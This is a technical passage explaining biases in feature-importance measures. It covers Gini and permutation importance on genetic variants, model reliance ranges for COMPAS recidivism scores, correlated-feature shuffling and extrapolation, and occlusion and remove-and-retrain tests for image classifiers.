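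### Features that mean nothing

A simple test of an importance score is to calculate it on data where no feature affects the outcome. All the features should then score about the same. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues ran this test in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), using simulated data for 120 people. The outcome was a coin flip. One feature was continuous, and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories.

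Over 1,000 runs, Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and for those with many categories, because the software can try more splits on them. There are 2^(k−1) − 1 ways to divide k categories into two groups, or 1 for two categories, 7 for four, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. *Splitting on categorical predictors in random forests* gives the example of a feature whose categories are the 28 EU countries, which allows about 134 million splits.

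When a tree has more splits to choose from, the best one looks better by luck. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips and each of the 20 categories has six people. If a tree sends the categories with mostly positive outcomes to one side and the rest to the other, predicting each side's majority would be right for about 66% of these people. With a two-category feature and 60 people in each category, it would be right for about 55%.

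Drawing people with replacement makes this worse. Some people appear two or three times in a tree's data and others not at all, which exaggerates any chance association in the original sample. The exaggeration is greater when each category has few people, and Strobl and colleagues point out that a larger study doesn't remove it.

Permutation importance did better, because patterns that appear by chance in the training data don't help predict outcomes for out-of-bag people. Its average score was close to zero for all five features, but the scores for the feature with 20 categories varied most from run to run. Trees split on that feature more often and nearer the top, so shuffling it sent more people down different branches, which sometimes improved the predictions and sometimes worsened them. A researcher with a single dataset gets only one of those scores and could easily mistake a high one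 for evidence that the feature matters.

Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category feature informative and counted how often it had the highest permutation importance of the five. They compared the standard forest with one that chooses splits without favouring features with many categories, and that draws people without replacement:

| Chance of a positive outcome in the two categories | Standard forest | Corrected forest |
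|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

Picking one of the five features at random would be right 20% of the time, so the standard forest was no better than chance at finding the weakest effect. Gini importance failed even for the strongest effect, scoring the informative feature only slightly higher than when that feature had no effect.

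The useless features also made the predictions less accurate. When the informative feature had its strongest effect, a model that used only that feature would be wrong 30% of the time. The standard forest was wrong 40% of the time and the corrected one 34%.

### Common variants that mean nothing

SNPs seemed to avoid this problem because they all have three values. In 2010 Calle and Urrea recommended Gini importance for genetic studies because its rankings changed less than those of permutation importance when they resampled the data. Nicodemus (2011) suggested that the rankings were stable because common variants ranked high and rare ones low in every sample, whatever their relation to the disease.

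Boulesteix, Bender and colleagues (2011), in *Random forest Gini importance favors SNPs with large minor allele frequency*, tested this explanation. They simulated 200 variants, 50 at each of four frequencies, and again made the outcome a coin flip. The variants were independent of each other, so the separate problems with correlated features that Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, describe could not affect the results. These are the scores from 100 datasets of 500 people each:

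| Minor-allele frequency | Median Gini importance | Middle half of permutation importances (× 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.58 | −13 to 9 |
| 10% | 0.87 | −17 to 14 |
| 25% | 1.5 | −26 to 21 |
| 40% | 1.9 | −30 to 26 |

The most common variants had more than three times the Gini importance of the rarest, though no variant had any effect. Permutation importance was again centred near zero but varied more for the features that trees used most.

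The gap in Gini importance remained in data on 10,000 people, where every variant took all three possible values. To find out why, Boulesteix and colleagues counted which variants one forest used at each level of its trees. In the first three levels, each frequency group supplied about a quarter of the splits. From the fourth level on, the common variants supplied the most splits, and beyond about the twenty-fifth level the trees almost never used variants with frequencies of 5% or 10%.

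The nodes at the bottom of a tree are small, so everyone in a node often has the same number of copies of a rare variant, and the tree can't split on it. In a node of five people, the chance of this is 60% for a variant with a frequency of 5% and about 3% for one with a frequency of 40%. A bigger study doesn't help much because the software keeps splitting until the nodes are small. A minimum node size can also rule out a split on a rare variant, since separating its few carriers may create a node below the limit.

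### Equal effects, unequal scores

Boulesteix and colleagues also simulated variants with real effects. One variant at each frequency had an odds ratio of 3, which means that each copy of the minor allele triples the odds of disease. Another at each frequency had an odds ratio of 1.5, and the remaining 192 had no effect. The medians for 500 people were:

| Minor-allele frequency | Gini, no effect | Gini, odds ratio 3 | Permutation, odds ratio 3 (× 100,000) |
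|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 1.5 | 88 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 3.0 | 246 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 5.9 | 670 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 7.7 | 909 |

A rare variant that tripled the odds of disease had a Gini importance of 1.5, slightly lower than that of a common variant with no effect. With 10,000 people, every variant with a frequency of 40% ranked above every variant with a frequency of 5%, regardless of their effects. More data made the scores less noisy, so the wrong order became more consistent.

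Permutation importance separates variants with strong effects from useless ones, whose scores stay near zero. But for the same odds ratio, it still gives the most common variant ten times the score of the rarest. One reason, as with rare yes-or-no features, is that shuffling a rarer variant changes fewer people's values, about 18% at a frequency of 5% compared with 61% at 40%.

That accounts for a factor of about 3.5 in the tenfold difference. When shuffling changes a common variant, it also more often changes it by two copies, and the forest has many more carriers to learn the effect from. The pattern does not require a particular way of choosing splits. Boulesteix and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the trees with logistic regressions, and forests with corrected split selection also gave the most common variant about ten times the score of the rarest.

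### Facts about the model and facts about the disease

Whether these scores are wrong depends on what a researcher uses them for. In the coin-flip simulations, the forests did split on the useless common variants, so changing a person's value for one of them could change the trees' votes. A high Gini importance correctly shows that the trees relied on the variant, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the variant affects the disease. Similarly, a low score for a rare variant with a strong effect can accurately describe a forest that hardly uses it.

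The number of possible splits and the disappearance of rare values both affect training and so change the model itself, whereas shuffling happens after training and leaves the model unchanged. A model may respond strongly to a rare variant and still lose little accuracy when an analyst shuffles that variant's values, because so few people's values change. Someone who doesn't know that the low score is an average over everybody could be misled about the model as well as the disease.

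A model may still use a feature whose permutation importance is zero. The useless variants with a frequency of 40% had scores centred near zero, yet the forests used them more than any others.

This distinction also matters for SHAP. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, attributes a bias in SHAP values for trees to including the people whose data were used to train each tree, and proposes a remedy. A geneticist looking for causes of disease needs the correction, because a large SHAP value for a useless variant is a false lead. But that value may be right for someone checking what the forest does, since an overfitted forest does respond to useless variants.

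### Correcting the scores

The corrected forest in the experiment by Strobl and colleagues is trained differently in two ways. At each node, it first tests each feature's association with the outcome and picks the feature with the smallest p-value, the probability of an association at least that strong arising by chance. The test accounts for the number of categories, so a feature with 20 categories needs a stronger association to be picked. Each tree also trains on 63.2% of the people, drawn without replacement. Strobl and colleagues found that both changes were necessary, because features with many categories still had an advantage when only the splits were changed.

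The gains were smaller on real data. Strobl and colleagues tried the forests on 876 sites in plant RNA. The task was to predict whether the cell edits each site, using 41 features with four categories each and two continuous measurements of folding energy. The standard forest was wrong 29.0% of the time and the corrected one 27.9%, and the importance rankings were broadly similar, which is plausible because nearly all the features had the same number of categories. The corrected forest took about 4.8 seconds to train, compared with 0.2 for the standard one.

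Another approach keeps the standard forest and estimates how high each feature would score if it were unrelated to the outcome. Altmann and colleagues introduced it in *Permutation importance* (2010). The analyst records each feature's Gini importance, shuffles the outcomes among the people (not the features, despite the paper's title), trains a new forest and records the scores again. Repeating this many times gives each feature its own range of chance scores. The features keep their categories, their frequencies and their correlations with each other, so a common variant is compared with the high scores that common variants get by chance. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data* uses a modified version to choose features for detecting hepatitis C in blood serum.

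The simulations by Boulesteix and colleagues show roughly what such a comparison would do, if the scores of useless variants at the same frequency stand in for the shuffled ones:

| Variant | Median Gini importance | Middle half of scores for useless variants of that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, odds ratio 3 | 1.5 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| 5%, odds ratio 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| 40%, odds ratio 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
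| 40%, no effect | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |

The rare variant with a strong effect now stands out, and the common one with no effect doesn't. But the rare variant with an odds ratio of 1.5 is barely above the chance range, while the common one with the same odds ratio is far above it. No correction can make up for having only 49 carriers in the study. The comparison measures the evidence that a variant has any effect, so a common variant will still tend to rank above an equally harmful rare one.

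The method is also slow, because every shuffle requires a new forest. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and about two of 200 useless variants would reach it by chance. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a correction that removes the bias caused by both the number of categories and minor-allele frequency, and it takes barely longer to compute than the ordinary Gini score.

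Boulesteix and colleagues recommend permutation importance over the uncorrected Gini score, with several shuffles per feature for stability. They also suggest shallower trees, which avoid the tiny nodes where rare variants disappear. Trees with a single split were nearly free of bias with 10,000 people, but they are too simple for most data, so the analyst has to choose an intermediate depth.

Researchers still publish uncorrected Gini rankings of mixed features. *Treatment burden and health-related quality of life in adults with multiple conditions* ranks a health index first, followed by household income, healthcare spending, frequency of exercise and number of chronic conditions. The first three usually take many values, so they may rank highest partly because they offer more possible splits. Rare categories can also affect permutation importance. *Predicting clinical trial duration via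 statistical and machine learning models* found that some features had low permutation importance despite fairly large correlations with a trial's length. It attributes this to overlap with other features and to yes-or-no features having too few cases of one value to influence the model much.

### Effect per carrier and variance explained

Even a score with no bias from training would require a choice about how to weigh rare variants against common ones. Boulesteix and colleagues concede that "bias" has no clear meaning once variants have real effects. A rare and a common variant with the same odds ratio are equally important to the people who carry them, but not to the population as a whole.

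The effect per carrier, such as the odds ratio, is useful to a patient who has the variant, or to a biologist who wants to know which genes can cause the disease. It doesn't depend on how many other people carry the variant, although the precision of the estimate does. The variance explained measures how much of the difference in risk between people comes from this variant. If the variant has frequency q and each copy adds b to the log-odds, the variance explained is 2q(1 − q)b², so a variant with a frequency of 5% needs an odds ratio of about 2.5 to explain as much as one with a frequency of 40% and an odds ratio of 1.5.

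Boulesteix and colleagues worry that rankings that favour common variants will lead researchers to overlook rare ones that contribute to "missing heritability", the inherited variation in a disease that known variants don't explain. Heritability is a share of variance, so a single rare variant can usually account for only a little of what is missing, even if it is dangerous to its carriers. Many rare variants together could account for much more, but a ranking that scores them one at a time may place each near the bottom.

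## Recidivism scores: shuffling, dropping and refitting correlated features

The genetic variants in those simulations were independent, but features in records about people are usually correlated. Older defendants have had more time to accumulate convictions, and arrest records largely repeat the charges. When features are correlated, shuffling one of them may show that the model depends on it heavily, even though a model retrained without it might predict just as well.

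American judges use risk scores when they decide on pretrial release, sentences and parole. One such score, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), rates the risk that a defendant will offend again. Northpointe, now part of Equivant, developed COMPAS and keeps the formula secret. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, but it could still depend on race through proxies, which are features that carry information about race.

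Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, estimated how much COMPAS relies on race and sex without seeing its formula. They used public records from Broward County, Florida, which include defendants' COMPAS scores, and kept the 3,373 people recorded as African-American or Caucasian. They couldn't run COMPAS on altered records, so they trained and examined their own models, which predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending rather than whether a person reoffended.

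Fisher and colleagues used five features in their models. They called three of them "admissible": age, number of prior offences, and whether the current charge was a felony. They called the other two, race and sex, "inadmissible", and noted that neither label is legally precise.

### Error after shuffling, divided by error before

Permutation importance is usually a difference between two errors. Fisher and colleagues took the ratio, which they call model reliance:

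MR(f) = error with the feature switched / error with the data intact

Switching race and sex means giving one defendant the race and sex of another and measuring the model's error on the result. This error is averaged over all possible pairs of the 2,873 defendants kept for testing, about 8 million pairs, whereas ordinary permutation importance uses one random shuffle. The ratio is the error after switching divided by the original error, so 1 means the error is unchanged and 2 means it doubles.

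The ratio also depends on the model's original error. If switching a feature adds 0.5 to the squared error, the ratio is 1.5 for a model whose error was 1, but 6 for a model whose error was 0.1.

Fisher and colleagues derived a formula for a yes-or-no feature in a model that has learned the true average outcomes. If the feature has prevalence p and shifts every prediction by b, the formula reduces to

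MR = 1 + 2p(1 − p)b² / σ²

where σ² is the squared error before switching. The term 2p(1 − p)b² is the permutation importance from the census example, so rare features get low values here too. The formula also translates a ratio into points on the score. If half the defendants have the feature and σ is 2 points, a ratio of 1.09 corresponds to a shift of about 0.85 points, and a ratio of 1.56 to about 2.1 points.

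### The range over models that fit nearly as well

Two analysts can fit equally accurate models to the same data and find that one relies on race while the other doesn't. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. A single stand-in for COMPAS could therefore mislead. Fisher and colleagues instead consider every model in a chosen class whose error is at most slightly above that of a reference model. They report the lowest and highest reliance among these models, a range they call model class reliance:

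MCR = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f with error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε

They set ε to a tenth of the error they had estimated in training. The class consists of flexible models that predict a defendant's score from how closely the defendant resembles 500 people in the training data. The models need to be flexible because a poor model of one feature can make another look influential. Suppose a secret score falls steeply with age among young defendants and then levels off, and black defendants are younger on average. A model that is linear in age would predict scores that are too low for the youngest people. It could then use race to correct part of that error, even if the score ignored race.

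They also calculated drop-and-retrain importance as a ratio, which they call algorithm reliance because it compares two models that share only a training procedure.

| | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, features switched | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Features dropped, model retrained | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range over models that fit nearly as well | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
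| The same range, with a 95% margin for sampling error | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play anywhere from no role to a modest one in the COMPAS score, and matter less than the other three features. The 0.94 means that, with only 500 people to learn from, the model predicted slightly better when it was retrained without race and sex.

The upper limit of 1.56 means that switching race and sex raises the error of a well-fitting model by at most 56%. This is small compared with the other features, but by the formula above it could correspond to a shift about as large as the model's typical error, which a defendant might not consider small. The ordering of the two groups is a little less certain than it appears from the third row, because the margins in the last row overlap between 1.62 and 1.73.

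Applying these ranges to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on the features as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues tested a similar assumption in simulations by fitting straight-line models to a curved relationship. Their intervals contained the true reliance at least 95% of the time when the curve was moderate, but not when it was stronger. Larger samples generally made these failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. For COMPAS, the true value is unknown, so the ranges can't be checked this way. The model class also caps reliance on the admissible features at 3.61, so COMPAS may rely on them more than the range suggests.

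### Two records of the same thing

An invented example shows why shuffling and retraining disagree. Suppose court records list each defendant's prior arrests and prior charges, both rescaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. A risk score is the sum of the two, plus random variation with a variance of 1 that no model can predict. An analyst's model has learned the sum exactly:

f = arrests + charges

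| What the analyst does | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Leaves the data intact | 1.00 |
| Shuffles arrests among all defendants | 3.00 |
| Shuffles arrests among defendants with the same number of charges | 1.04 |
| Deletes arrests and retrains | 1.02 |
| Shuffles arrests and charges together, as a pair | 8.96 |
| Deletes both and retrains | 4.98 |

Shuffling arrests triples the error, because the model still adds each person's arrest count, which now comes from someone else. Deleting arrests and retraining raises the error by only 2%, because the new model nearly doubles the weight on charges, from 1 to 1.99. Both results are correct, since the original model relies heavily on arrests but a retrained model can predict the score almost as well without them.

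The increase from shuffling would be the same however strongly the two features were correlated. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) makes this point about models that use two correlated features, and counts it as a violation of one of its conditions for a reliable explanation. That criticism is fair if the score is meant to show which information is redundant, but less fair if it is meant to describe the model, which gives arrests the same weight whether or not charges could replace them.

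*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which uses shuffling to study mathematical invariants, warns of the opposite problem, that shuffling can underestimate the importance of correlated features because the model can get similar information from the other one. The example partly supports this. Shuffling arrests multiplies the error by 3 in the model that splits the weight between the two features, and by 8.8 in a model that uses arrests alone, f = 2 × arrests, which is almost as accurate, with an error of 1.02. But a trained model doesn't give charges more weight when arrests are shuffled. It only keeps the part of the prediction that already came from charges.

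A third model, f = 2 × charges, is equally accurate and doesn't use arrests at all. If the analyst accepts any model within 2% of the best error, model class reliance on arrests therefore runs from about 1 to about 8.8. The range is this wide because the analyst can't tell from the data which of these models produced the score.

### Deleting race but keeping its effect

Other features can also be proxies for race. Suppose half the defendants belong to racial group A, and a model adds 2 points to each of their scores. Suppose also that 90% of group A live in the north of the county, compared with 10% of the other defendants. Where a defendant lives has no direct effect on the score.

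A developer now deletes the group column and trains a new model to predict the old scores. In the north, 90% of defendants belong to group A, so the most accurate model adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points there. In the south it adds 0.2. Members of group A get 1.64 extra points on average and everyone else gets 0.36. The gap between the groups falls from 2 points to 1.28, so 64% of it remains even though the address is the model's only information about group membership.

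In general, if nothing else separates the groups, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of variance in group membership that the other features explain. Each further proxy can raise that share. The new model also gives some people higher risk scores than the old one did. A person outside group A who lives in the north used to get no extra points and now gets 1.8.

The tests on the group column give these results:

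| Test | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the column among all defendants, old model | 2.00 |
| Shuffle it among defendants in the same area, old model | 0.72 |
| Delete it and retrain | 0.36 |
| Shuffle it, new model | 0 |

The last result is zero because the new model has no group column. It accurately describes the model's inputs, but anyone who concluded from it that the groups get similar scores would be badly wrong. The 0.36 is also easy to misread. Retraining reduces accuracy only slightly because the address preserves most of the effect, so a low drop-and-retrain score for race can mean that the remaining features are good proxies.

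Fisher and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving their models a race column, which COMPAS itself lacks. If COMPAS used a proxy for race that is missing from the Broward data, such as an address, the race column would capture some of the proxy's effect on the score.

This works less well when the proxy is in the data. Fisher and colleagues point out that arrest rates differ by race, particularly for misdemeanours and drug offences, so prior convictions may be a proxy for race as well as a reasonable predictor of risk. Because their analysis counts prior offences as admissible, it can't show how much of their effect comes from their association with race, and it doesn't limit the total difference between the scores of black and white defendants.

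### Rows that describe nobody

Shuffling one of two overlapping features also creates unrealistic inputs, rows unlike anything in the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats two examples from earlier work: children who are retired, and people who graduated from high school before they were born. In the Broward data, shuffling age alone could give an 18-year-old the criminal record of a 60-year-old. The model was not trained on anyone like this, so its prediction is an extrapolation.

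This problem didn't arise in the arithmetic for arrests and charges, because the model there was the correct formula and would be right even for a defendant with an impossible combination of features. Models that learn from data are rarely that reliable. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) argue in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that analysts should stop shuffling features and feeding the shuffled data to the original model.

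The main test by Hooker and colleagues, which Borgonovo and colleagues reuse, has ten features that each vary between 0 and 1. Five have a weight of 1 in the formula for the outcome, and the others have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Hooker and colleagues generated the data first with independent features, and then with a correlation of 0.9 between two of the features with a weight of 1. They fitted random forests, neural networks and linear models to samples of 200 rows. An importance score that described the formula well would rank all five features with a weight of 1 equally. When two of them were correlated, however, shuffling gave both too much importance in the random forests and neural networks.

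In a simpler case, the outcome depends on x₁ alone, and x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁ but has no effect. Nearly all the data lie along a diagonal where both are low or both are high. Shuffling x₂ creates rows in the empty corners, such as one with a high x₁ and a low x₂.

Each tree in a random forest divides the space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome in each one. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must reach the diagonal to contain any data. Some trees extend it along x₁ and others along x₂, so they average outcomes from different parts of the diagonal. The forest's prediction for the corner therefore depends on both features, and x₂ looks important.

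Neural networks fail in a less regular way. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that their predictions diverged sharply away from the diagonal. These fluctuations increase the error after shuffling and so raise the importance score. Linear models don't have this problem, because shuffling feature j raises their squared error by an average of 2βⱼ² times the feature's variance, where βⱼ is its coefficient, however the features are correlated.

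Extrapolation explains only part of the correlated features' higher scores in the forests. Hooker and colleagues add that two correlated features with real effects produce a stronger joint signal, so trees split on one or the other more often. That part of the higher score also reflects how the forest works on ordinary data.

They also compared rankings on real data, using a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and used the original forest, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new one, probably because features such as the season carry much of the same information. An analyst who kept only the features that scored highest with the first method might have chosen temperature over the year and ended up with a worse model.

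Shuffling one feature can create rows that are impossible by definition. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) uses features that describe the image left by a shower of particles, including its size, width, length and density. Density is the logarithm of size divided by width times length, so shuffling density alone almost always contradicts the other three. The paper still uses shuffling, which it describes as more reliable than Gini importance, but warns that these contradictions can make the scores misleading.

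This criticism applies less to the COMPAS analysis. Fisher and colleagues switched age, prior offences and felony charge as a group, so an 18-year-old's age stayed with that person's record. The only new combinations were of these three features with race or sex. Some of these may be rare in the data, but none is impossible.

A model can also behave differently on unrealistic test rows than on real ones, which weakens an audit that relies on them.

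### Shuffling among similar people

Conditional shuffling avoids most unrealistic rows. In Fisher and colleagues' conditional version of model reliance, two people exchange values of a feature only if all their other features match. For example, if a model predicts promotion from age and wealth, exchanging wealth between people of the same age measures how much the model relies on information that wealth contains and age doesn't.

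Exact matches are common when the other features have few possible values, as with the two areas of the county above, but they become rare as features are added. When matches are rare, Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. A defendant's new age would be the age predicted from their record plus another defendant's prediction error (actual age minus predicted age).

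This method can produce impossible values. Borgonovo and colleagues show that when two features range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, some of the new values fall outside that range. The problem is clearer with a yes-or-no feature. Suppose the other features give one defendant a 30% chance of being in group A, and the defendant is in it, so the error is 0.7. Adding that error to another defendant's 60% chance gives a membership of 1.3, which is as meaningless as the fractional races in the first law-school counterfactuals.

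As a remedy, Borgonovo and colleagues replace each value with its rank in the data, convert the ranks to a bell curve, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back, which keeps the new values within the range of the data. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are related in the way a bell-curve model allows. The remedy suits age or income, but not unordered categories such as region or race.

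Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022), in *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, developed a version that handles both types. They build on knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that keep the correlations among them but add no information about the outcome. The program generates the copies one feature at a time:

- for a numeric feature, it predicts the value from the other features by linear regression, and draws a new value from a bell curve around the prediction
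- for a categorical feature, it estimates the probability of each category from the other features, and draws a category with those probabilities

The analyst then replaces a feature with its copy and measures how much the original model's error increases. A statistical test shows whether the increase is larger than chance would explain.

In simulations with two numeric features and two categorical ones with ten categories each, this method detected a relevant categorical feature about 90% of the time with 2,000 rows. An older method, which turns categories into columns of zeros and ones and treats them as normally distributed, detected it only about half the time with 7,000 rows. Both methods wrongly flagged an irrelevant categorical feature about 5% of the time, as intended. The older method also did well when features had only two values. The new method needs each category to occur reasonably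 often, so it helps little with very small groups.

Blesch and colleagues also tried several methods on the prices of 4,463 round diamonds. Ordinary shuffling gave high scores to length, width, depth and carat (the weight), and low scores to colour and clarity. Their conditional method and drop-and-retrain importance both gave higher scores to carat, colour and clarity. Blesch and colleagues explain that length, width and depth determine the weight, so they add nothing once the model includes carat.

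By the same reasoning, carat should score low too. If length, width and depth determine the weight, carat adds no information to them, and a perfect conditional test would give all four features low scores. Carat may score high here because the weight depends on the product of the three measurements, which a linear regression can't reproduce exactly. The artificial copy of carat would then differ from the true weight by more than it should. For drop-and-retrain importance, the forest may also have had trouble approximating the weight from the measurements. A conditional score therefore depends on how well a second model predicts one feature from the others, as well as on the model under study.

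### Describing the model or describing the data

Hooker and colleagues recommend either conditional shuffling or retraining, and found that several versions of these methods ranked features nearly the same way in their simulations. They proved that, for a linear model, dropping feature j and retraining raises the squared error by about βⱼ²δⱼ², where δⱼ² is the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. Conditional shuffling raises the error by about twice as much for every feature, so the ranking stays nearly the same. The increases of 0.02 and 0.04 in the arrests example follow this rule.

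The formula also shows that these methods can give a feature a score near zero even when its coefficient is large, because δⱼ² approaches zero as the other features get better at predicting feature j. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and they consider removing pairs of features together and retraining to be the most reliable check. In the arrests example, deleting either feature alone raises the error by 0.02, but deleting both raises it by 3.98.

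Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that understating a feature's importance is as serious a fault as relying on extrapolation. They treat the trained model as a fixed function and want to know how each feature affects its output. In a linear model, a unit change in feature j changes the output by βⱼ regardless of how feature j correlates with the other features, so they argue that the importance score shouldn't depend on those correlations either. This matters most if the correlations could change, for instance because an engineer starts to control two correlated settings separately.

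Their argument is persuasive for an audit of race. In the example with two areas, the old model adds 2 points for every member of group A, however accurately addresses reveal the group. Yet shuffling within areas lowers the group column's score from 2 to 0.72, and the score would fall to zero if addresses revealed the group perfectly. An auditor who used this conditional score would find the least evidence of discrimination in the most segregated county. Borgonovo and colleagues note that with ordinary shuffling, the expected change in the predictions is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. Blesch and colleagues likewise suggest ordinary shuffling for checking whether a model is fair, and conditional methods for learning about the data.

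Shuffling can still misstate the size of a real effect. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test to warn analysts when extrapolation has distorted a score. It also says that when two correlated features have much higher ordinary scores than conditional scores, this is a sign that extrapolation has inflated the ordinary ones. But the two kinds of score measure different things, so they can differ widely without extrapolation being the cause. In the arrests example, ordinary shuffling adds 2 to the error and conditional shuffling adds 0.04, although the model makes no extrapolation error. An analyst therefore needs separate evidence, such as the test, to blame extrapolation.

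The disagreement continued in 2026, when Borgonovo and colleagues called unrestricted shuffling flawed and extended the criticism to SHAP, which also combines values from different people. One of them, Cynthia Rudin, also co-wrote the COMPAS analysis, which used unrestricted shuffling for its main results and offered the conditional version as an extension.

Borgonovo and colleagues and Zhu and Apley have both proposed ways to avoid extrapolation without lowering the scores of correlated features so much. They divide a feature's range into short intervals and move each person's value only across the interval that contains it. For example, they might change an 18-year-old's age to 20, but not to 60. Zhu and Apley add up the resulting small changes in the prediction along paths that stay close to the data, and use the variance of the totals as the importance score. In their experiments, this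 gave nearly the same rankings as shuffling when the model extrapolated well, and more reliable rankings when it extrapolated badly.

The method depends on changing a feature in small steps, which is possible for age and the number of prior offences but not for race. To learn how a model uses race, an auditor still has to choose whether to shuffle it among all defendants or only among similar ones.

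## Images and text: blanking out pixels, words and passages

Unlike a defendant's age, a single pixel of a photograph doesn't mean anything by itself. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, and changing one rarely affects what the picture shows or how a model labels it. A word carries more meaning than a pixel, but words like "not" and "it" mean little without the words around them. An analyst who explains an image or text model therefore has to decide how much to remove at once, as well as what to put in its place.

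### A grey square over a dog's face

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises the object in a picture or guesses from the background. They used the original form of occlusion, covering part of the picture with a grey square and recording how far the probability of the correct class fell. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how moving the square in fixed steps, left to right and top to bottom, produces a map of the whole picture.

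In one picture, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most likely label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. A strong response inside the network didn't mean a large effect on the output. In a picture of a car, the network's strongest internal feature responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

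The map depends on the size of the square. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog as long as one eye is visible, and the eyes are 40 pixels apart. A 20-pixel square covers only one eye at a time, so the probability hardly changes and the eyes look unimportant. A 60-pixel square can cover both, which makes the eyes look like the most important area. But the larger square also covers part of the nose, and the map can't show whether the eyes or the nose mattered.

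The colour of the square matters too. In a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, covering pixel i with colour r changes the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − r)

This is the same product of sensitivity and distance as in the loan score. A grey square over a grey elephant changes the pixels little, while a black square changes them a lot. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along the path from a reference image to the real one, also multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its real and reference values. With a black reference image, every black pixel therefore scores zero, even if those pixels show a black cat.

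Researchers have tried other fills. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) mentions blacking out irregular regions, as LIME does, and the taxonomy describes a version that uses random pixels. None of these fills is neutral, because a network trained on ordinary photographs has not learned that grey means "missing". It treats the grey square as part of the scene, with a colour and four sharp edges. The covered picture is an unrealistic input, like the 18-year-old with a 60-year-old's criminal record.

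### Deleting the important pixels and training again

Retraining can teach a network to ignore the fill. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used it to test methods that rank pixels by importance. (Their paper is separate from the one by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou on shuffling.) The test is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

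1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the ranking is good, deleting the top-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more than deleting random ones. Sara Hooker and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time, on three datasets: ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs of many kinds of object; Food 101, with 75,750 photographs of dishes; and Birdsnap, with 47,386 photographs of birds. They made 540 altered versions of these datasets, including some that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them, and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 in all.

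In the first experiment, deleting 90% of the pixels at random reduced the original network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network failed mainly because these images were unlike those it was trained on.

The next table gives the accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels deleted. A lower number means a better ranking.

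| Pixels deleted first | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edges in the picture | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Largest gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |

The three widely used methods in the fourth to sixth rows did worse than random deletion. According to the paper, this was true at every level of deletion, but in its full results guided backpropagation did slightly better than random deletion at 10% on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared, which adds noise to the picture 15 times, squares the gradient each time and averages the results, did far better than anything else in the table.

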